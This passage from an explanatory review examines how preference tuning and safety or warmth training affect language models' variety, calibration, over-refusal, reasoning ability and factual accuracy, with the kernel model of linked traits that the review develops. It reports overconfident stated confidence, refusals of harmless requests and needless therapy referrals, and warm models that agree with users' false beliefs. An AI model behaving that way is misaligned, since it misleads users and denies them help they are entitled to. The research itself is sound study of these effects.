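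The contests can't establish that correlation, though, because they mixed poems from three models. West and Potts also didn't ask whether the poems made sense, so a preference for originality could have been hidden if some of the original poems were incoherent.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* provides some evidence that unusual stories contain more errors. Its authors used the final Zephyr model to try to make pairs of equally good stories, one more predictable than the other. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.3 made stories far more surprising but damaged some of them. One described a map that showed a river, then said the river had vanished centuries ago, then asked why it was missing from the map. In four pairs that the authors read without knowing which was which, the high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the ordinary ones all scored 5.

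Choosing the most and least predictable of the ordinary stories caused a similar problem. Across eight pairs from both methods, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The readers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs and found it more creative in six. Raters who care only about coherence could therefore end up selecting for predictable stories. Eight pairs and two readers are far too few to measure the effect, and four of the pairs were picked because they were extreme.

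Sui's results suggest that surprise is linked with errors only in very surprising text. A model trained on expert writers' preferences tended to score more surprising sentences slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for machine-written ones. In about a third of the tests, quality peaked at a high level of surprise and then declined. If raters agreed with those experts, rewarding quality would not by itself make ordinary prose more predictable.

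Errors also can't explain why tuned models favour the number 7, because 3 is an equally correct answer. Selection could have amplified the base model's slight preference for 7, or the models could have learned the human habit of choosing 7 from examples. Errors can't explain the hide-and-seek results either, since no hiding place is better than another, and those results show that DPO contributed. Varying the KL penalty in a task like these would be a good test of whether strong selection is responsible, but West and Potts compared only finished models.

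Changing the reward is another way to find the cause, and the clearest example comes from image generation. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX using rewards from a model trained on people's choices between pictures. They measured variety with 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, styles, layouts and lighting. One standard training method raised the average reward from 0.310 to 0.367 but reduced the score for range of artistic styles from 0.179 to 0.044. The other three measures of variety also got worse, and the model drew nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people.

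Chen and colleagues blame the reward model, which gave high scores to glossy, over-rendered pictures that people liked less. They adjusted it to reduce this bias and trained FLUX again. The style score rose to 0.253, above where it had started, and the original reward still rose to 0.343. Preference training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's range, and what the reward favours makes a large difference. Weaker selection may account for some of the improvement, because the corrected run raised the original reward by less. The study avoids one problem with the language experiments, since every run started from the same model with no imitation stage in between.

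No study of writing has yet separated all the explanations. That would require people to rate many answers from one supervised model for originality, coherence and overall preference, and then tuning that model at several KL strengths. More originality does not always bring more errors, however. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained a model to combine the variety of a base model with the quality of a tuned one. People rated its stories as more creative than the ordinary tuned model's 70.3% of the time, and the researchers found no loss of quality.

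## What does preference tuning do to calibration?

A model that gives the same answer nearly every time has lost variety, and it may also be overconfident. Suppose a model is asked about many little-known bridges, and for each bridge it gives the same opening year in 99 of 100 tries. If only 70% of those years are correct, its consistency overstates its accuracy. Researchers who compared open models before and after post-training found that this kind of calibration got much worse. The evidence is more mixed for the confidence that models state in words, which is all that most users see.

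### Three kinds of confidence

A language model can show confidence in at least three ways, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers get this from the probabilities of the letters A to D. On an open question, the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so they can sample many replies and count how many share a meaning. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is when asked, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". Hedging is the doubt it expresses in ordinary prose without being asked.

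How often a model gives an answer, the confidence it reports, and how it words the answer can indicate different levels of certainty. For example, a model might answer "1912" in 95 of 100 tries, report 70% confidence when asked, and write "1912" without qualification when not asked about its confidence.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

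$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so its confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average.

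A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change if a model inflates all its confidences equally. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

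### Two ways to become overconfident

Raters may penalise hedging, as voters on LMArena did. A reward model that learns this penalty selects directly against hedged wording, so tuning with it will push hedges out of right and wrong answers alike. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites Leng and colleagues (2025) as finding that reward models used with PPO often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct.

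Strong selection can also make a model overconfident when the reward is perfectly honest. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. The reference model is calibrated, so it gives A 70% of the time. If each answer earns a reward equal to its chance of being right and τ is 0.1, the ideal formula gives

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} \approx 2.3 \times 55 \approx 127$$

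The tuned model gives A about 99% of the time, although A is still right only 70% of the time. At τ = 1, it would give A 78% of the time. No rater in this example dislikes hedging, and no trait has to be correlated with any other. An automatic check that scores each answer 0 or 1 has the same effect if the model can't distinguish the questions where A is right from those where B is right.

This second change is not clearly a fault. A student who thinks an exam answer is 70% likely to be right should always choose it, and the tuned model does much the same. Its accuracy on a single try rises from 58% to nearly 70%. But its answer probabilities now reflect how often it will choose each answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. This matters if a person takes repeated identical answers as confirmation, or if software uses the probability to decide when to ask for help.

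The two mechanisms should have different observable effects. Sharpening affects answer probabilities under almost any reward, but it doesn't by itself lead a model to write "certainly" or to claim 99% confidence when asked. A bias against hedging affects the wording, and only where raters dislike hedging or reward models score it lower.

### Before and after tuning

The best-known early source on this loss of calibration is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which reported that RLHF had made the model's answer probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later releases did not repeat this before-and-after comparison. Calibration also varied greatly between models at that time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, they were right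 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are well calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities. If a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by making the answer a little less likely. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it should preserve calibration too. The theory does not predict that preference tuning or training with verifiable rewards will do so.

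The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, but many tuned models were overconfident. In one set of models, Mistral 7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This differs from the loss of variety in Olmo 3, most of which happened during supervised fine-tuning, but we can't tell from one set of models how general the difference is.

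Step-by-step reasoning can worsen calibration even without tuning. Base models that reasoned this way on school mathematics became underconfident. Their replies were split among several answers, but the most common answer was almost always right.

Calibration losses in finished open models are large. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options each. The base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for their tuned versions. Accuracy changed by at most about 3 points. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

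Sharpening would produce this pattern. In the example with answers A and B, A is the most probable answer both before and after tuning, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test would stay the same while confidence rose from 70% to 99%. But Hu and colleagues compared base models with finished models, so their figures also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning and any other training stage.

The chat format also adds slightly to calibration error. Tuned models normally receive a question inside markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on another multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, with and without these markers. Tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average without the markers, and adding them raised it by a further 0.03.

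### Asking the model how sure it is

If tuning mainly sharpens answer probabilities, a model might still be able to report its uncertainty when asked. Tian and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Just Ask for Calibration*, where the stated confidence of models tuned with human feedback was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in all six of their tuned models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, the ECE was 0.11 for answer probabilities and 0.41 for stated percentages. However, their test asked about each of the four options as if the model had given it as its answer, so three times out of four the model had to reject an answer presented as its own. A user would normally ask only about the answer the model had chosen.

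In the same study, presenting an identical answer as the user's suggestion lowered the tuned models' stated percentages by 18 points on average. It lowered their ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high", by 27 points on a 100-point scale. ECE fell by 0.18 for the percentages and 0.26 for the ratings in words. Attributing a model's answer to the user is therefore an easy way to reduce the model's overconfidence.

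Base models were also poorly calibrated when stating percentages in this test, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52, but every one got worse with tuning. The advantage Tian and colleagues found seems to depend on the model and how it is asked.

A more direct experiment rewarded a model for sounding certain and found no clear effect on its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on questions with a planted wrong answer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with that answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards. If training had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

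Despite its title, the paper is weak evidence in either direction. The uncertainty range for each ECE ran from roughly 0.08 to 0.13, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, but the reward was for wording. Sahoo attributes the model's resistance partly to earlier instruction tuning, which may already have damaged its calibration.

### Rewards for being right

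Verifiable rewards provide a cleaner test of sharpening, because there is no rater who might dislike hedging. But they encourage guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks share this flaw and proposes penalizing confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3 and "I don't know" scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Such a rule would teach a model when to abstain, but not how to distinguish 80% confidence from 95%.

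In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of its answer probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.25.

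Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training worsened calibration, because a measure that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36. This measure can't be larger than ECE under the formula they give, so they must have calculated it differently, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.43 to 0.36. The covariance rule may explain this drop. If a share p of answers is right, a reward of 1 for each right answer raises accuracy at the rate p(1−p) as selection pressure increases. Average stated confidence rises at that rate times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. If right answers average 90% confidence and wrong ones 80%, each percentage point of accuracy gained raises stated confidence by only 0.1 points. Because accuracy rises faster than stated confidence, selecting for correctness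 should reduce average overconfidence.

Training did make confidence less informative. In the same experiment, AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for answer probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53, little better than guessing, for stated confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar decline in two Qwen2.5-Math models. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its own solution. As GRPO made the models more accurate, this measure became worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues say this happens because GRPO reinforces all right answers to a question equally and treats all wrong ones alike, regardless of the model's confidence in them.

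Several corrections include the model's confidence in the reward. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts a Brier-score penalty for the model's stated confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict, because changes that increase an overconfident model's accuracy tend to increase its confidence too. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its answer first and its confidence second, and trains each part on a separate reward. It rewards the answer for being correct and the confidence for being close to a target that blends the answer's correctness with the share of correct answers in its group of samples. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests when the model had to state its confidence.

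| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The conflict looks milder in these averages than in Ma and colleagues' mathematics example. Accuracy on one set of competition problems was 40.0% after GRPO and 32.8% after RLCR, but the difference in average accuracy across all five tests was less than one percentage point.

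Wang and colleagues' method, CAPO, changes how strongly training reinforces each answer, concentrating on right answers to which the model gave low probability and wrong answers to which it gave high probability. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the seven-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead uses agreement between samples. Right answers get extra reward for matching the model's other answers to the same question, and wrong answers get extra reward for differing from them, so that errors no longer look like a consensus.

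All these corrections require the developer to know which answers are right. A developer can check a sum automatically, but much of preference tuning concerns advice, tone and other matters that have no such check.

### Mixing a tuned model with its base

Hu and colleagues tried a repair that needs no checks or further training. They merged each tuned model with its base model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The table shows the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The last two columns are scores on tests of following explicit instructions and avoiding toxic text, and higher is better on both.

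| Weight on the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following instructions | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half merge was more accurate than either parent and had half the tuned model's ECE, which is the result Hu and colleagues emphasise. But it lost about half of the improvement in following instructions and all of the improvement in avoiding toxic text. With a weight of 0.9, the model still followed instructions well, but it lost about two-thirds of the safety improvement and its calibration improved only modestly.

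The trade-off was better for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks. A weight of 0.9 cut its ECE from 0.20 to 0.07 without reducing accuracy. Merging requires access to both sets of parameters, so only the developers of closed models can merge them.

### Do frontier models still show the loss?

Published data can't show what preference tuning does to calibration in frontier models, because researchers outside the companies can test only the finished models, usually by asking them to state their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports accompanying nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

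Post-training doesn't always leave a model overconfident in what it states. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., July 2026) tests 15 closed models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer, and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.37.

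A model's calibration on one task is also a poor guide to its calibration on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz on reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on *ConfidenceBench*, was right 84% of the time, though its stated confidence averaged 98%. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 89%. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer closed models' judgements are more consistent with their stated confidence, but this consistency doesn't show that the judgements are right.

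The largest error in these tests was on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates for the 87 suitable conjectures averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled only nine.

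The model probably looks more overconfident than it is because it chose the conjectures that seemed most promising from a large field. Choosing this way favors conjectures whose chances it overestimated. Its estimates were still informative, with an AUC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

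## What else changes when models are trained to be harmless or warm?

Overconfidence can follow from training on almost any reward, but other side effects depend on what developers train for. Training a model to be harmless can make it refuse reasonable requests and sometimes reason worse. Training it to be warm mostly doesn't affect its refusals or mathematics, but may lead it to make more factual errors and agree with more false beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, so most of these side effects are not strictly responses to selection.

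### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The best-known early evidence comes from preference tuning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues, describes how crowd workers produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in two parts. For the helpfulness part, they asked a model for ordinary help and chose the better of two replies. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, and training then favoured the other one.

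A reward model trained on only one part did much worse than chance on the other. If the two preferences had been unrelated, the results would have been near chance, so they often conflicted. Whether they conflict depends on the prompt. The most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful, but a question about pumpkins creates no such conflict. Reward models trained on both parts learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusals elsewhere, and larger models did this better.

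Many early language models tuned with these rewards gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the rated data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Bai and colleagues think refusing was easier to learn because it only requires recognising a harmful request. The ratings made the problem worse because workers picked the worse reply, so models learned what to avoid but not how to give an excellent answer to a dangerous request, for example by explaining the danger and trying to change the person's mind. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved this.

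Therapy referrals for mild complaints look like a correlated side effect of selecting for harmlessness, and the strength of that selection seems to have exaggerated them. The researchers did not intend to reward these referrals.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is now rare on older tests but common on newer, harder ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026. They refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an early set of safe questions that sound dangerous, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject.

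Models that are safer by the usual measures also tend to over-refuse. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. A single cut-off for refusing could explain this. Suppose a model refuses any request that seems at least 50% likely to be harmful, and training lowers the cut-off to 20%. The model will refuse more of the harmful requests, but also more of the harmless ones that resemble them. Over-refusal would be a correlated response, and it would shrink if the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a correlation across models is weak evidence about what happens when training changes one of them, because the models differ in many other ways.

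Models that refuse more often aren't always safer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 questions about protein design, in sets of three that differed only in the risk of the target protein. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals overall but was the best at separating risky questions from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest questions.

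Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the language model. When Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5, a classifier blocked 794 of them and the model refused another 790. Side effects of training the language model can explain only the model's own refusals. Weidener and colleagues likewise attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the company's whole system rather than to the models' parameters.

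The wording of examples in supervised fine-tuning can cause over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with suitable replies. They kept the requests the same but varied whether the replies contained a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), reasons for refusing, or both. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered safe XSTest prompts and harmful prompts from another test.

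| Replies in the safety examples | Safe requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% |

After training on the first kind of reply, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim suggest that the stock sentence teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of a request. The experiment involved no rating or selection, so the over-refusal came directly from the examples.

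### The safety tax

A safety tax is a loss of ability caused by safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it after supervised fine-tuning. They started with s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. The examples came in two versions, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal and one with long reasoning. Accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science.

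| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short-reasoning examples | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long-reasoning examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short examples nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved accuracy. Imitation plausibly caused the drop in accuracy, since a model that learns to reason briefly about harmful requests may also reason briefly about mathematics. The researchers did not train another copy on equally short answers to harmless questions, which would have tested this explanation.

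Another result suggests that the loss of accuracy isn't simply a consequence of making a model safer. After training on the long-reasoning examples, a different model, LIMO-32B, fell from 49.5% to 41.4% on science questions, but its share of harmful answers hardly changed (29.5% before and 30.5% after). This doesn't fit a correlated response, which requires a change in the trait under selection. A third model lost only one point of accuracy with the same examples, perhaps because a closely related model had written them.

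Later work treats the safety tax mainly as a problem with the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several remedies, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can improve the trade-off, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the loss of reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts with supervised fine-tuning and then trains with verifiable rewards, to try to improve safety without weakening other abilities.

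Evidence on whether preference tuning reduces a model's other abilities is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that it lowered small models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and language but raised those of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes another study in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy in that study, though a slight loss remained. Hu and colleagues later used merging to improve calibration.

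### Warm models and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to make five models warmer: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They trained the models on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o, instructed to keep the facts unchanged, had rewritten in the style of a close and supportive friend. The trained models then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

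Training models to be warm raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, from original rates of between 4% and 35% depending on the task. (The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, 10 to 30 points.) The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Their error rate was about 7 points higher even without such a statement, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra agreement with the user.

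The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did equally well in mathematics. Only the smallest, Llama-8b, lost general knowledge, scoring 8.6 points lower on a multiple-choice test. The warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.

The models probably didn't copy the errors from their training examples, although the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies. The extra agreement may come more directly from the training, because the rewriting instructions asked for replies that validate the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend this to the user's beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that warmth and a reluctance to contradict people often occur together in human writing. If so, a model would have learned to associate them before any tuning.

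### Training in both directions

Comparing a model before and after warmth training can't show that warmth caused the errors, because any fine-tuning might have caused them. Breeders face a similar problem. If hens get lighter over ten generations of selection for more eggs, the cause could be poorer feed. To check, a breeder can select a second line for fewer eggs under the same conditions, as geneticists did with the fruit flies bred for many or few bristles. Feed should affect both lines alike, so if the high-egg line gets lighter and the low-egg line gets heavier, the likely cause is a genetic correlation between egg number and body weight. Chance could also make two lines differ, so a careful breeder keeps several of each.

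Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o in the opposite direction, using the same conversations in a cold style. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of test conditions, so the direction of training affected their error rates.

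The researchers conclude that this rules out the training process as the cause, but fine-tuning could still account for part of the loss in accuracy. Suppose errors rise by 8 points after warm training and don't change after cold training. If the two runs changed warmth by equal amounts in opposite directions, the warmer tone added 4 points and fine-tuning itself added the other 4. Fine-tuning also added 4 points in the cold model, but the colder tone reduced errors by the same amount. The results for Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, whose accuracy barely changed after cold training, fit this explanation. Llama-70b became more accurate after cold training, which is better evidence of a correlated response.

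A third set of models, fine-tuned on the same conversations with their tone unchanged, would show how much accuracy is lost to fine-tuning itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained such a set in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using about ten times as many conversations and three models with eight billion parameters. Averaged over trivia, misconceptions and medical questions, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss in these models. However, fine-tuning small models on a large dataset may have reduced accuracy enough to hide an effect of tone. The study also provides little evidence about how warmth affects agreement with users, because the models already sided with users more than 90% of the time before training.

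In another experiment, warm training used a smaller set of examples that more closely resembled the test questions. Factual accuracy hardly changed, but the models became 9 to 23 points less honest on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. All three models did better on that test when trained with a tone suited to each task, although some of those examples deliberately showed the model correcting a user.

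Researchers can also compare both directions without training. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play agreeable and disagreeable characters. In some models the agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but in others there was no difference or the disagreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation between warmth and agreement may therefore vary between models, as genetic correlations can vary between populations.

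Shi and colleagues also ran one small experiment involving selection in the strict sense. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model, with a reward based mainly on another model's ratings of its empathy. Its score for empathetic counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. They did only a single run, and did not try training in the opposite direction. The honesty test had only 125 questions, and the recall test required an exact match, so a change of wording could count as an error.

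A stronger test would be to tune two copies of one model at the same KL strength, rewarding warmth in one and penalising it in the other. The judge's instructions would need to be written carefully, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the judge's scoring rubric. Under the covariance rule, any correlated answer-level trait should change by equal amounts in opposite directions at low selection pressure. If strong selection itself reduces variety, the loss should appear in both copies, because the pressure term depends on the variance of the reward, which is the same whether warmth is rewarded or penalised.

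## Are traits tied together inside the model or only in the training data?

Tuning one copy of a model towards warmth and another away from it could show that warmth and factual errors go together, but not why. Two traits may occur together in the answers that raters reward, as when the short answers in a dataset also hedge less, or the same weights (the model's adjustable parameters) may produce both. Geneticists make a similar distinction between linkage disequilibrium (different genes that occur together) and pleiotropy (one gene with several effects).

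If short answers and a lack of hedging are linked only in the training data, a developer can remove the link by adding short answers that hedge. A link in the model's weights may survive that change, and it can also alter the model's behaviour on subjects that never came up in training.

### A counterpart of the G matrix

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about bridges and wants to know how this will affect its hedging on medical questions. Let r̄ be the average reward on the bridge questions and z̄ the share of medical answers that hedge. Both depend on the model's weights. The gradient of each, ∇r̄ or ∇z̄, lists how fast it changes as each weight increases.

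A training step of small size η moves every weight in proportion to its effect on reward, so the list of moves is η∇r̄. Each move changes medical hedging by the size of the move times that weight's effect on hedging. Adding up these changes gives

$$\Delta\bar z \approx \eta\,\nabla\bar z\cdot\nabla\bar r$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The error is of order η², so it is negligible for a small enough step.

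In a model with only two weights, if ∇r̄ is (3, 1) and η is 0.01, the weights increase by 0.03 and 0.01. If ∇z̄ is (−2, 1), medical hedging changes by −2 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = −0.05, a fall of five percentage points. If hedging on legal questions had the gradient (1, −3), it would not change, because the effects of the two weight changes would cancel.

We can't detect this effect from the answers to the training prompts. Suppose the model never hedges on the training questions, which are about bridges. Hedging then has no covariance with reward on those questions, so the covariance rule predicts no change, but medical hedging still falls by five points. If the model were a lookup table with a separate parameter for every answer to every prompt, training on bridge questions couldn't change its medical answers, because no parameter would affect both.

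To get the counterpart of the G matrix, treat hedging about bridges and hedging about medicine as two different traits, as Walsh does with the growth of pines in a greenhouse and in the field. If the reward is a weighted sum of traits, with weights β, then

$$\Delta\bar z_i \approx \eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,\beta_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla\bar z_i\cdot\nabla\bar z_j$$

This is Lande's equation with K in place of G. Traits on prompts outside the training set have a β of zero, like egg weight in the invented flock, but they still change if their gradients align with those of a rewarded trait. Like G, K is symmetric, so if a step that rewards brevity lowers hedging, an equal step that rewards hedging lowers brevity by the same amount. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for the influence of single training examples on each other.

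*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, applies the same idea to individual answers. It uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) for how training on one prompt changes the first token of the reply to another. The formula multiplies the direction in which the training example pushes the model's output, the similarity of the two prompts' gradients, and a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Replies to two prompts can therefore change together even if the prompts share no words.

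Breeders' predictions get worse as selection changes the G matrix, and K, the table of gradient similarities, also changes as training moves the weights. Several studies suggest that K changes slowly. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested a fixed K on 14 language tasks and found that it often described fine-tuning when they posed the task as filling in a missing word. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), K changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also describes K as relatively stable. However, this stability did not allow researchers to foresee the best-known link between traits in the weights.

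### Insecure code and malicious advice

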